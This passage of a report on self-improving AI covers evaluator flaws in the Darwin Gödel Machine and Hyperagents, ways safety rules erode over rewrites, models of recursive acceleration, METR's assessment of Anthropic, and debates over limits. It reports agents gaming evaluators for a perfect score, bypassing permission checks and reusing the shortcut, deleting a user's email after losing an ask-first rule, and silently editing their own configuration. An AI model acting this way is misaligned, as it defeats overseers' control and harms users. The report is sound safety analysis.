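A fixed evaluator is a useful limit on a self-improving system. The agent can't make the test easier, and people can compare scores from the first round with scores from the last. The test also directs the improvement, since an agent gains no advantage from getting better at something the test ignores. A system judged on programming problems, for example, has no particular pressure to become better at persuading people.

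But the test also stays in one place while every new version tries to score well on it, and any flaw remains there for later versions to find. Suppose that one rewrite in a hundred happens to exploit a flaw. A developer who tests a single new version will probably never notice. Over 150 rewrites, the chance that at least one exploits it is

$$1-(1-0.01)^{150}\approx 0.78$$

and the agent that does so gets a high score, which improves its odds of becoming a parent. A test that is adequate for checking one product can therefore be inadequate for steering a long search.

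Letting the agent edit the evaluator would make this worse, since the easiest way to get a perfect score would be to change the scoring. It makes more sense for people to change the evaluator from outside, by replacing old tasks and holding some back for a final check. In the main experiments, the o1 model that proposed improvements on SWE-bench could see the private tests for the failed task, which was not ideal. The researchers had to read through the changes to check for copied answers, because they could not detect copying from the score alone. They found no agent that had simply copied in the answers, and the transfer results on SWE-bench suggest that the gains were mostly real.

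### Hyperagents

The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine practise programming, and since rewriting an agent is also programming, they are practising self-improvement too. Most self-improving systems would lack this advantage. An agent that learned to write better poetry, for example, would not become better at editing its own code.

In *Hyperagents* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tried to remove this dependence. A hyperagent is a single, fully editable program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself. The meta agent's initial instruction was simply to modify any part of the code. An earlier system, Gödel Agent, could also edit its own method of modification, but it did not keep a branching archive of earlier versions.

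| Part of the system | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and working methods | Editable | Editable |
| Procedure for deciding what to improve next | Fixed | Editable |
| Rule for choosing parents | Fixed | Fixed, except in one side experiment |
| Evaluator and tasks | Fixed | Fixed |
| Underlying language model | Fixed | Fixed |

On programming, the hyperagents did about as well as the older system, rising from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent on the full Polyglot benchmark. The researchers then tried two different tasks in the same run. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted or rejected a research paper. The other was to write a reward function, a formula that defines the goal for a simulated four-legged robot learning to move.

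Median accuracy on the papers over five runs rose from zero to 71 per cent. The first agent scored zero only because it didn't give its answers in the required format. Guessing would get about half of them right, so the real gain in judgement was perhaps 20 points. The robot score rose from 0.060 to 0.372, slightly above the 0.348 from a function that rewarded only height. With that function, the robot learned to stand as tall as it could, while the evolved agents usually wrote functions that taught it to jump.

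When the original meta agent made all the rewrites, the scores were much lower, at zero on the papers and 0.213 on the robot. This is better evidence for recursion than the Darwin Gödel Machine gave, because the tasks were no longer mainly practice at rewriting agents. But a version of the older system that people had adapted to these tasks by hand reached 59 per cent on the papers and 0.348 on the robot. The hyperagents' lead over it was not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that methods of improvement a system designs for itself work better than ones people design.

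The hyperagents began keeping a history of scores and notes on what had gone wrong. In one case the system detected that it was accepting 99 per cent of papers, which made it no better than guessing. After it added a check for this kind of bias, its accuracy recovered to 63 per cent.

### Measuring improvement at improving

A higher task score does not directly show that a system has become better at improving itself, so Zhang and colleagues measured that ability separately. They prevented a meta agent from changing itself and let it produce up to 50 new task agents for a task it had never seen, grading solutions to mathematical Olympiad problems. Its result was the best new agent's score minus the score of the agent it started with.

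| What the researchers carried over from earlier runs | Median gain after 50 attempts |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 |
| The task agent only | 0.10 |
| The meta agent only | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

A meta agent that had evolved on tasks involving research papers and robots was far better at producing agents that grade mathematics than one that had not evolved. The evolved task agent contributed little to this improvement. This is the clearest measurement so far of a system getting better at improving agents in general, not just at one job.

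The starting agents scored about zero, and the original one again failed because it did not answer in the right format, so some of the 0.62 must come from fixing the format. The advantage shrank when the researchers allowed more time and let the meta agents keep changing. After 200 rounds, the systems that began with evolved hyperagents reached 0.64 and those that began from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that could be chance. The earlier experience helped the systems improve sooner but may not have helped them reach a higher score in the end.

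In these experiments, improvement levelled off within a few hundred rounds and did not resemble the intelligence explosion that Good described. The researchers agree that they have not demonstrated self-accelerating improvement. They suspect that the fixed tasks and evaluator may have caused the plateau, and the frozen language model could be another reason.

In another experiment, hyperagents could also rewrite the rule for choosing parents, starting from random choice. In every run, the agents soon reinvented a standard method for balancing promising options against neglected ones. The average score across the paper and robot tasks was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice throughout and 0.532 for the human-designed rule. With only five runs of each, none of these differences was statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that making more of the system editable gives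 better results than careful human design.

According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine, another successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, guides its search by how productive an agent's descendants are as a group. An agent's own score can be a poor predictor of this. Live-SWE-Agent, also a successor, rewrites its tools while working on a task. This could help it adapt faster, but it leaves less opportunity to test a change before the agent relies on it.

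### Whether safety behaviour survives rewriting

The instruction to leave the markers alone was a small safety rule, and in one line of agents it lasted fewer than two full rewrites. Larger systems will have rules that matter more, such as asking permission before using someone's account. A self-improving agent could lose such a rule without anyone wanting it to, because a version that ignores the rule finishes more tasks.

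*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI system might pass a failure on to later models. Two coding agents each find a way around a permission check. The first uses it once and keeps no record, so the shortcut is not passed on. The second saves it as a reusable skill, gets a high score for the finished task, and uses the skill again in later work. A new model trained on that work may then learn the same shortcut.

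They describe six ways in which safety can weaken over successive updates:

- Intent drift: the system's priorities shift, as when a research agent comes to prefer publishable findings to checking old ones.
- Error accumulation: later updates build on earlier mistakes.
- Experience contamination: false or hostile information gets into the memories that the agent uses for later decisions.
- Safety-property erosion: a constraint weakens while performance on the task improves.
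- Evaluator drift or distortion: the test changes, or was biased to begin with, and favours unsafe versions.
- Risk inheritance: an unsafe tendency passes to descendants or to other systems that learn from them.

These categories overlap, and the perfect-score case fits at least two of them because the agent broke a rule while its score improved and the evaluator rewarded the violation. The paper's taxonomy is a separate list of five areas where unsafe changes can arise or persist: the agent's stored memories and tools, the model's weights, the evaluator and other feedback, the computers the system runs on, and the procedures that produce later updates.

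Gong and colleagues cite experiments on most of the individual steps. Some show that hidden behaviour in a model can survive later safety training, and others that a trait can pass from one model to another through generated data that never mentions it. Researchers using a test called EAL-Bench linked false memories of having permission to unauthorised actions. Others have studied "misevolution", meaning harmful change in an agent through its own updates, including how feedback can corrupt an agent's memory.

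Most of this evidence covers one or two steps of the process. Gong and colleagues note that such findings don't by themselves show that safety drifts over many updates. To test for drift, researchers need to examine intermediate versions as well as the last one, and trace particular changes through successive versions. Descendants that fail in the same way may not have inherited the fault from a common ancestor. All the agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, use the same language model, so a shared fault could just as easily come from the model.

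Some simple arithmetic shows why long sequences matter. Suppose each accepted rewrite has a 2 per cent chance of disabling a safeguard that nobody tests, and no later rewrite repairs it. The chance that the safeguard still works after $n$ rewrites is

$$(1-0.02)^n$$

which falls to about 49 per cent after 35 rewrites. If a test catches nine out of ten of these losses and the system discards those versions, the figure is 93 per cent. The 2 per cent is only an illustration, since nobody has established a general rate for real systems.

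Rewriting left nearly half of the new agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run unable to edit code reliably enough to pass the first tests. The ability survived in the archive because the system tested every new agent for it and discarded those that had lost it. A safeguard that the system doesn't test for would not be protected in this way.

The same process can also strengthen safety behaviour if the evaluator rewards it. The agent that scored 1.67 did report its tool use more honestly than its ancestors. Zhang and colleagues reasonably suggest including safety and transparency in what the system optimises, but this also makes the safety test a target, and the perfect score came from this kind of experiment. A check that only screens out bad versions would put less pressure on the agents to look safe, though Ofria's case shows that they could still evolve to get past it.

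### How open-ended these systems are

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a paper on automated algorithm design, calls Hyperagents and Gödel Agent "fully open-ended" because they can edit their own method of modification. That ability isn't enough under the definition at the start of this report, which requires a system's output to stay both novel and learnable for an observer.

A programmer who reads the archives can probably learn from them, because the code is legible, each agent has a known parent, and the hyperagents leave notes explaining their changes. Continuing novelty is more doubtful. If the observer cares about performance, the plateau within a few hundred rounds suggests that the systems are at best finitely open-ended, like the game-playing agent AdA. An observer interested in the programs themselves might keep finding surprises for longer, but some of those would be different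 ways of writing the same tool. Neither study measured an observer's prediction errors, so the label "open-ended" reflects the designers' hopes more than their results.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues propose extending the process by letting the tasks and the evaluator change along with the agents. New tasks would give the agents new things to learn, much as a richer world might have done for Tierra's programs. People would then have to check the tests as well as the agents, because a rising score could mean either a better agent or an easier test.

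## How fast self-improvement could run

Self-improvement speeds up only if a system's ability grows faster than the difficulty of finding the next improvement. A simple model expresses this comparison as a single number, and in 2026 economists and AI researchers tried to estimate that number from what AI companies had disclosed.

### The feedback condition

Suppose that AI systems do all the research on their own software, and that a system twice as capable gets through twice as much research a month. Let $S$ be their capability, $E$ the total research they have done so far, and $r$ the number of times that capability doubles when $E$ doubles once:

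$$S\propto E^{\,r},\qquad \frac{dE}{dt}\propto S$$

For $S$ to double, $E$ has to grow by a factor of $2^{1/r}$, so each doubling takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much research as the one before. But the systems doing the research now work twice as fast. The time each doubling takes therefore changes by a factor of

$$\frac{T_{n+1}}{T_n}=\frac{2^{1/r}}{2}=2^{1/r-1}$$

If $r$ is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last. At exactly 1 they all take the same time, and below 1 they get slower. In the table, the first doubling always takes 12 months.

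| | $r=1.3$ | $r=1$ | $r=0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | × 1.7 | × 2 | × 2.7 |
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 10.2 months | 12 months | 16.2 months |
| Third doubling | 8.7 months | 12 months | 21.7 months |
| Tenth doubling | 2.8 months | 12 months | 14.5 years |
| Total for ten doublings | 5.4 years | 10 years | 53 years |

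With $r=1.3$, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into just under seven years. This is Good's intelligence explosion in mathematical form. The formula must break down at some point, since nothing physical grows without limit.

The cases are hard to tell apart early on. Capability quadruples in 22 months when $r=1.3$ and in 28 months when $r=0.7$, and noisy measurements could easily hide that difference.

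Even in the fast case, each doubling takes 70 per cent more research than the last. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the same point about technology in general, that improvements can take more and more work while progress still accelerates in calendar time. This happens when more contributors work in parallel, or when they share results so that nobody has to repeat the work.

The formula leaves out mainly computing power, the time that experiments take, and human review. A more capable system can design better experiments, but it still needs chips to run them on and must still wait two months for a two-month training run to finish. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months, and 3 months of every doubling go to training runs and review that no software can shorten. With $r=1.3$, the first three doublings take 12, 10.7 and 9.5 months, and no later doubling can take less than 3. The explosion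 turns into steady exponential growth, though still at a rate of up to four doublings a year.

If a company keeps buying more chips, its systems can improve faster and faster even when $r$ is below 1. Acceleration alone therefore doesn't show that the feedback could sustain itself.

### Estimating the strength of the loop

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI capabilities would keep accelerating if outside inputs, such as human researchers and training compute, stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1.

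- Return to research: how much a company's algorithms improve when it puts in more research. Both have roughly tripled each year, which gives a value of about 1.
- Effect of algorithms on capability: the researchers measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. A 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 index points, which gives a value of 6.5.
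- Effect of capability on research: how much more research gets done when the models gain one index point. Nobody has measured this well.

The product exceeds 1 only if the last quantity is more than $1/6.5$, so each extra index point has to raise research productivity by more than about 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reports of their own gains that the figure has been around 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. The product is then about 0.6, which corresponds to $r=0.6$ in the simple model. If outside inputs were frozen, each doubling would take about 1.6 times as long as the one before. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that self-sustaining acceleration is probably not happening yet, but that the feedback seems to be getting stronger.

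The researchers call this a rough calculation, and changing one input can reverse the answer. The figure of 3 for yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency comes from a 2024 study of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model. They also cite a 2026 estimate of 10 for the whole training process. If that is right and nothing else changes, the return to research doubles and the 15 per cent requirement falls to about 7, which the observed 9 per cent would meet. But research effort may also have grown faster than they assumed, which would raise the requirement again. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

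The loop's strength can also change over time. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each using half the computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the computing power needed for that process to zero, training becomes only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to verify, as in making existing models run faster, and least in designing new kinds of model. Systems might also become much better at optimising algorithms without improving nearly as much at other useful work.

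In a slower loop, better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold early in 2026. This loop could keep progress accelerating as long as investors and customers keep paying, even if the research loop alone is too weak to do so.

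### What Anthropic has reported about itself

Most of the available data comes from one company, Anthropic. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation paper, found that the leading laboratories do not systematically report how much of their research is done by AI or how many improvements come from AI's ideas.

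In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of AI's part in its own research. *What "RSI" means* (Scribner, 2026) reports that AI led about 26 per cent of the work and collaborated on 90 per cent. Anthropic put the AI-led share at under 1 per cent in February. The ratings are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to make them.

The index measures who does the work, not how fast the work goes. If AI did a quarter of the research instantly and the rest took as long as before, research overall would go only a third faster.

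Anthropic's figures for output are higher. In the second quarter of 2026, its developers produced eight times as much code as they had before coding agents. The Decoder quotes the company as saying that this "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In a March survey of 130 employees, the median respondent estimated a fourfold increase in output. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, an eightfold increase implies that researchers get more than twice as much done, though some of his colleagues disagree.

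By October, employees who answered informal polls estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, because people answered with little effort and because one person's gain is not the company's. Some arithmetic shows how far apart the two can be. If AI makes people 12 times faster at half the work that goes into a new model and does nothing for the other half, the whole goes

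$$\frac{1}{0.5+0.5/12}\approx 1.8$$

times as fast. An honest report of a twelvefold gain is therefore compatible with a company that has not quite doubled its pace.

Anthropic's safety policy measures the pace of progress across the whole company, and defines a doubling as a year in which its models improve as much as they would have in two years at the earlier rate. In its August risk report, Anthropic estimated that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and wrote that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

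### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR's researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They had benchmark scores for unreleased models and figures on computing power and staffing, and they conducted about 15 interviews with employees.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Figures in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and Infobae's article show that the result depends a good deal on which models the analysis includes.

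| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own figure, published with its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 |
| With newer, unreleased models added | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| The assessors' overall judgement | About 2, possibly 1.3 or 3 |

The figure of 1.4 may be due to Anthropic's earlier scores being too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or to its models being less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The assessors also warned that the earlier period may have been unusually slow and that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to verify, so the real acceleration could be smaller.

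They attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, though they were very unsure of the figure. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Employees told them that AI mostly assists people and rarely contributes entirely on its own. This fits an index in which AI collaborates on nearly everything but leads only a quarter of it.

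METR found that AI had nearly doubled the pace of progress at a company whose supply of chips was still growing. Cunningham, who also works at METR, and his colleagues asked what would happen if that supply stopped growing, and found that the feedback was too weak to sustain itself. Both findings can be true, because AI can double the pace of research as it takes over more of the work, and progress can still slow down later if each new improvement is much harder to find. The studies also cover different periods. Cunningham's team published in September, using gains reported since the launch of coding agents, and METR's data included models that finished training as late as October.

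On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the policy's threshold for accelerated research. The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the first was about one model and the second was about the company's overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Anthropic did not disclose which models it had in mind or how fast it expected them to make progress.

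Outsiders can verify very little of this. The terms of access let Anthropic remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and show competitors how to go faster. His concern is reasonable, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement on the points that matter most, including the 80 per cent figure.

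Anthropic's interests could also bias the figures in either direction. The company was about to sell shares to the public, and investors might like to hear about rapid progress, but a figure above two would have triggered the commitments in its safety policy. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public version of the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it free use of their models.

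### Reasons to expect less

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, doubts that faster progress on benchmarks means faster progress towards self-improving AI. Companies train their models heavily on problems whose answers a computer can check, and benchmarks consist of the same kind of problem. Getting better at these problems does not necessarily make a model better at choosing a good research question or noticing that an approach has failed.

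Salvaggio cites an experiment in which agents worked on the research questions behind unpublished papers submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference. The agents did the engineering well, but they used feedback poorly and kept going with approaches that were obviously not working. The papers' human authors judged the results a failure. Salvaggio also worries that adding more agents may contribute little, because a thousand agents running on the same model tend to converge on the same ideas.

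This is good evidence that agents could not yet replace human researchers. It does not conflict with METR's finding, because Anthropic's researchers were still choosing the questions and deciding when to start again. The experiment matters more for what happens next, because if people have to keep making these decisions, the time they need will limit the pace, however quickly AI does everything else.

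Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, calls the idea of AI generating ever better AI by itself "nonsense". He says in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* that self-improving programs have existed for decades. He argues that to improve itself recursively, a system would also have to enhance its own training and hardware, and test the results exhaustively in the real world.

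There is already modest evidence against his point about training. The same article describes A-Evolve-Training, an AI system that tried different ways of training a 30-billion-parameter language model and slightly raised its benchmark scores over four rounds. His points about hardware and testing are stronger. Chip factories take years to build, and better software can't make a year-long trial finish in a week. These delays act like the fixed 3 months in the earlier example, so they are better reasons to expect a limit on the speed of self-improvement than to expect it never to happen.

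METR's researchers looked for such limits and found no sign that computing power, data or a lack of new algorithmic ideas would hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. They said they were not confident in their view of the possible bottlenecks, which had changed several times during the assessment. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. The finding is therefore among the weakest parts of the public case, though forecasts of further acceleration depend on it.

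### How forecasters have done

Recent forecasts have tended to underestimate how much AI research would speed up. According to thezvi, METR's own team had not expected to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Thezvi also calculates that AI research has sped up several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, a detailed 2025 scenario of very rapid progress.

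METR also had to revise one of its own trends. Its time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR originally estimated that this length doubled every seven months, or roughly tripled every year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the revised data from early 2026, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every three and a half months. It forecasts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, as companies use up the easy gains from a newer training method. Growth in Anthropic's benchmark scores had not slowed by October 2026, but those scores are a different measure and the forecast covers 2027 as well.

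Others have overestimated progress. In 1965, Good thought that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century. People can also misjudge how much AI is helping them while they use it. In a trial by METR in early 2025, software developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI, but believed that it made them faster.

In a follow-up later that year, METR (2026) found an effect of about 4 per cent among newly recruited developers, too small to distinguish from zero. This result is harder to interpret because the experiment may have missed the developers and tasks that AI helped most, in which case the real benefit could be much larger. As AI tools become normal, it gets harder to find people who will work without them for comparison.

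Some current forecasts will be easy to check. Salvaggio reports that in November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted that AI systems as good as the best human AI researchers were "a couple of months away". According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote at the end of that month that AI could not yet build its own successor but might be able to in the near future. In the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain says that anyone with a firm timetable is deluded or selling something, but adds that some of the most aggressive guesses of 10 or 15 years ago have come true.

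Past forecasting errors in one direction are weak evidence about the direction of the next one. Forecasters who underestimated the pace of progress in 2026 could now overestimate it, especially if the acceleration proves temporary. But their errors show that a plan has to allow for a wide range of speeds. Suppose a company needs 12 months to build a safeguard. At the old pace, the safeguard would have to work on models one year more advanced than today's. If progress is now 1.3 to 3 times as fast, it would have to work on models that would have taken between 16 months and three years to arrive at the old pace.

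A company also cannot assume that it will notice a change of speed when it happens. In October 2026 Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. Zinner compared the filings and found that a week later Anthropic added that this had already happened. Benchmark scores describe models whose research is already finished, and checking the scores takes more time. In the eleven weeks that METR spent at Anthropic, a company working at twice its former pace would have made as much progress as it used to make in about five months.

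## The case for letting projects proceed without fixed limits

Some researchers and philosophers think that fixed limits would do more harm than good, even though people have less time to respond to a system that improves faster. Almost all of them still want safeguards, but they object to setting a project's limits before anyone knows what it will produce.

### Limits could remove what people want from the system

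Hughes and colleagues argue that an AI system must be open-ended to become superhuman in general, meaning better than any person at a wide range of tasks. They say that training on a fixed collection of human data won't make a system open-ended, because an observer who knows the data well enough eventually finds nothing new in the model's output. A better dataset would not solve the problem, since people seldom keep full records of how ideas and inventions develop. The system would have to work as scientists do, proposing explanations, testing them and building on the ones that survive.

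The best direction for such a search is hard to predict. Hughes and colleagues describe POET, a program that trains simulated agents on obstacle courses that change over time and occasionally moves an agent from one course to another. Some agents eventually used skills from other courses to master a course they could not learn through direct training. A rule that kept every agent on the task its designers cared about would have prevented that transfer of skills.

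Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, explain why open-ended creativity is hard to control. The designer of an ordinary AI system trains it towards a chosen goal, such as labelling pictures correctly, but the designer of an open-ended system sets only the conditions, such as a world where programs must survive and reproduce, and hopes that something useful will emerge. The agents that emerge may have aims that match neither the conditions nor the designer's hopes.

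Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the trade-off between benefit and risk by imagining two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share all their findings. In the other, a central agency decides what they work on and restricts what they tell each other. The second society would probably make much less progress, but the first might discover and publish better ways to make weapons. Ecoffet and colleagues do not choose between them, and say it is unclear how to get the most benefit for the least risk.

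In the World Economic Forum's *Is it dangerous to have robots evolving by themselves?* (2015), the roboticist Fumiya Iida defends his team's work on evolving robots. The team built a "mother" robot that assembled small crawling robots from one to five motorised plastic cubes, tested them, and based each new generation on the best of them. The best crawlers in the last generation were twice as fast as the best in the first, and some had designs that engineers would probably not have tried. Iida warns that undue fear could stifle such research, though he also wants people to monitor and control it.

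His robots surprised their makers even though no crawler had more than five cubes and none could build another robot. Of the bounds described at the start of this report, only those on variation and self-modification directly restrict what a system can invent. A limit on copies or computing power slows the search but doesn't restrict its direction. The argument from creativity is therefore a good reason to avoid bounds on variation and self-modification, but a weak reason to avoid the others.

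Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, reply more directly to Hughes's team. They argue that an open-ended system is unpredictable by definition, so a safety check soon goes out of date. Let $R_t(A)$ be the harm that an observer at time $t$ expects from an artifact $A$, and let $\epsilon$ be the most that people will accept. A check can establish that

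$$R_t(A_{\text{next}})\le\epsilon$$

while some later artifact has $R_t(A_{\text{later}})>\epsilon$. Passing the check today therefore doesn't certify what the system will make next year.

They also cite reports about OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own accounts. In one case, the agent's working memory filled up, and the process that condensed it dropped an instruction to ask before acting. The agent began deleting its user's email, and the user could not stop it remotely. In another, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks.

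These incidents are better evidence than the formula, because something can be hard to predict without being dangerous. The counter that moves at each coin toss gets steadily harder to predict but is harmless. Unpredictability is a strong reason to bound an agent with access to someone's email, but a much weaker reason to bound a robot that glues cubes together in a laboratory.

Hughes and colleagues accept much of this. By their definition, a system stops being open-ended for people once they can no longer follow it. They regard human understanding and guidance as minimum requirements for any open-ended system worth building, so some control is part of their goal. They disagree with Sheth's team mostly about whether safety research should come first or proceed alongside other work.

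### An end to scarcity

The physicist Freeman Dyson gave the most ambitious account of the benefits in a 1972 lecture quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. He imagined an "egg machine" whose descendants would specialise and work together like the cells of a bird. They could build cities and power stations, plant gardens or raise chickens. Rich and poor countries could then grow so fast that economic limits would no longer determine how people live.

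Dyson returned to the subject in 1979 with thought experiments about machines that would transform deserts and other planets. As *More Recent Developments* recounts, he noticed that these schemes seemed to offer something for nothing, because people pay for the first machine and the rest build themselves. He did not claim to know whether this would overturn the conventional wisdom of economists, but he expected the question to be a central concern of the twenty-first century.

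If he was right about the benefits, delay does considerable harm. Suppose that lunar factories double in number every year. Starting one year late halves the number at every later date for as long as the doubling continues, so after ten years there are 512 factories instead of 1,024, and anyone who needed the missing output has to go without. But the late project reaches 1,024 factories only one year after the early one would have. A year's delay is reasonable if it prevents a disaster that would end the project.

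Dyson did not present abundance as a reason to do without limits. He warned in the same lecture that unwise use offered "a rapid road to ecological disaster", and he assumed that the machines' programs would always remain under human control. Most of the benefit he described comes from manufacturing, which does not require replicators to spread freely. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* suggests keeping them inside a controlled factory, where they would make simpler products for use elsewhere. A medical robot that works inside the body, for example, does not need to copy itself, and it is smaller and more efficient without the machinery for copying.

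A bound on self-modification might be a greater handicap. NASA's 1980 study team thought that a machine able to survive and reproduce in unstructured surroundings would probably have to reprogram itself to some extent. But its owners could supply some of the changes. The physicist Frank Tipler proposed sending new designs by radio to self-replicating probes in other solar systems, so that they would never become obsolete. This would be far easier on the Moon, where a signal from Earth arrives in just over a second.

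Even a machine that does exactly what its designers intended can produce too much. In Philip K. Dick's story "Autofac" (1955), each automated factory keeps to its own territory, but no limit applies to the network as a whole. The network keeps using up the planet's minerals after a war because the survivors have no way to tell it that the war is over. The design error is realistic, since the Xerox worm also had a limit on the wrong quantity.

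Abundance would not automatically reach everyone, either. Lewis (2009), writing about the ethics of nanotechnology, asks how people would earn a living if machines did all the work, and whether all the wealth would go to the machines' owners. Replication can make goods cheap, but whether it benefits rich and poor alike, as Dyson promised, also depends on who owns the replicators.

### Learning by doing

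Many people apply the precautionary principle to new technology. In a common version, people should not undertake an activity that could cause severe harm until they have good evidence that it is safe. In 2004 the philosopher Max More proposed replacing this with a "proactionary principle". *The Proactionary Principle* begins from the claim that freedom to innovate is "highly valuable, even critical, to humanity". More wants anyone proposing a restriction to judge risks by the available science instead of popular fear, to count the benefits that would be lost, and to keep the restriction in proportion to the likely harm.

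More (2006) complains that the precautionary principle is biased against human inventions and takes no account of proportion. Econlib (2007) explains his underlying idea as opportunity cost, meaning that progress people prevent is as much a loss as visible damage. Nobody campaigns for a medicine that was never invented, so a regulator is likely to hear more about harm from new products than about harm from their absence.

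The philosophers Mark Bedau and Mark Triant take a related view of protocells, simple artificial cells that could reproduce and evolve. In their chapter of Bedau and Parke's 2009 collection *The ethics of protocells*, they defend "cautious courage" over precaution when people have to decide without knowing the likely consequences. *Social and ethical checkpoints for bottom-up synthetic biology, or protocells* (Bedau, Parke and colleagues, 2009) proposes checkpoints for researchers to consider the work's social and ethical effects as it advances.

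All these writers expect people to learn from experience with a new technology. How well this works depends on how much harm the first mistakes do. The early years of genetic engineering are a useful test because scientists restricted their own work before they had much experience with it.

### What happened after Asilomar

*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) describes how, in 1972, Paul Berg's group at Stanford joined DNA from a virus that can cause cancer to DNA from *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. The next step was to put the combined DNA into living bacteria, but Berg decided not to after another scientist raised concerns. A year later, new methods made it much easier to combine DNA from any two organisms. In July 1974, a committee that Berg chaired called for a voluntary halt to three types of experiment, and everyone complied.

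The halt lasted until February 1975, when an international conference at Asilomar in California replaced it with guidelines. The guidelines set four levels of precaution for different experiments and deferred the most dangerous ones. The US National Institutes of Health made them a condition of its funding, and companies followed them voluntarily. As evidence accumulated, the authorities relaxed the rules, and by 2015 few constraints remained. The accidental hazards that had worried the scientists turned out to be almost non-existent.

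More's supporters can fairly say that the halt slowed promising research to prevent a danger that didn't exist. The harm from a later restriction is clearer. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, US authorities banned the use of genetically engineered microbes outside sealed laboratories, including one that ate oil. The ban held back the use of bacteria to clean up pollution for a few years, until scientists improved oil-eating strains without genetic engineering. In field tests in 1988, bacteria removed oil at about a fifth of the cost of earlier methods.

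But the scientists at Asilomar carried out most of their experiments under the guidelines, and what they learned allowed them to loosen those restrictions later. Dyson himself thought that the Foresight Guidelines, a proposed code for nanotechnology, might be "a bit too cautious", but that people could relax them with experience, as they had done for recombinant DNA. His remark supports starting with strict rules and revising them, rather than starting with none.

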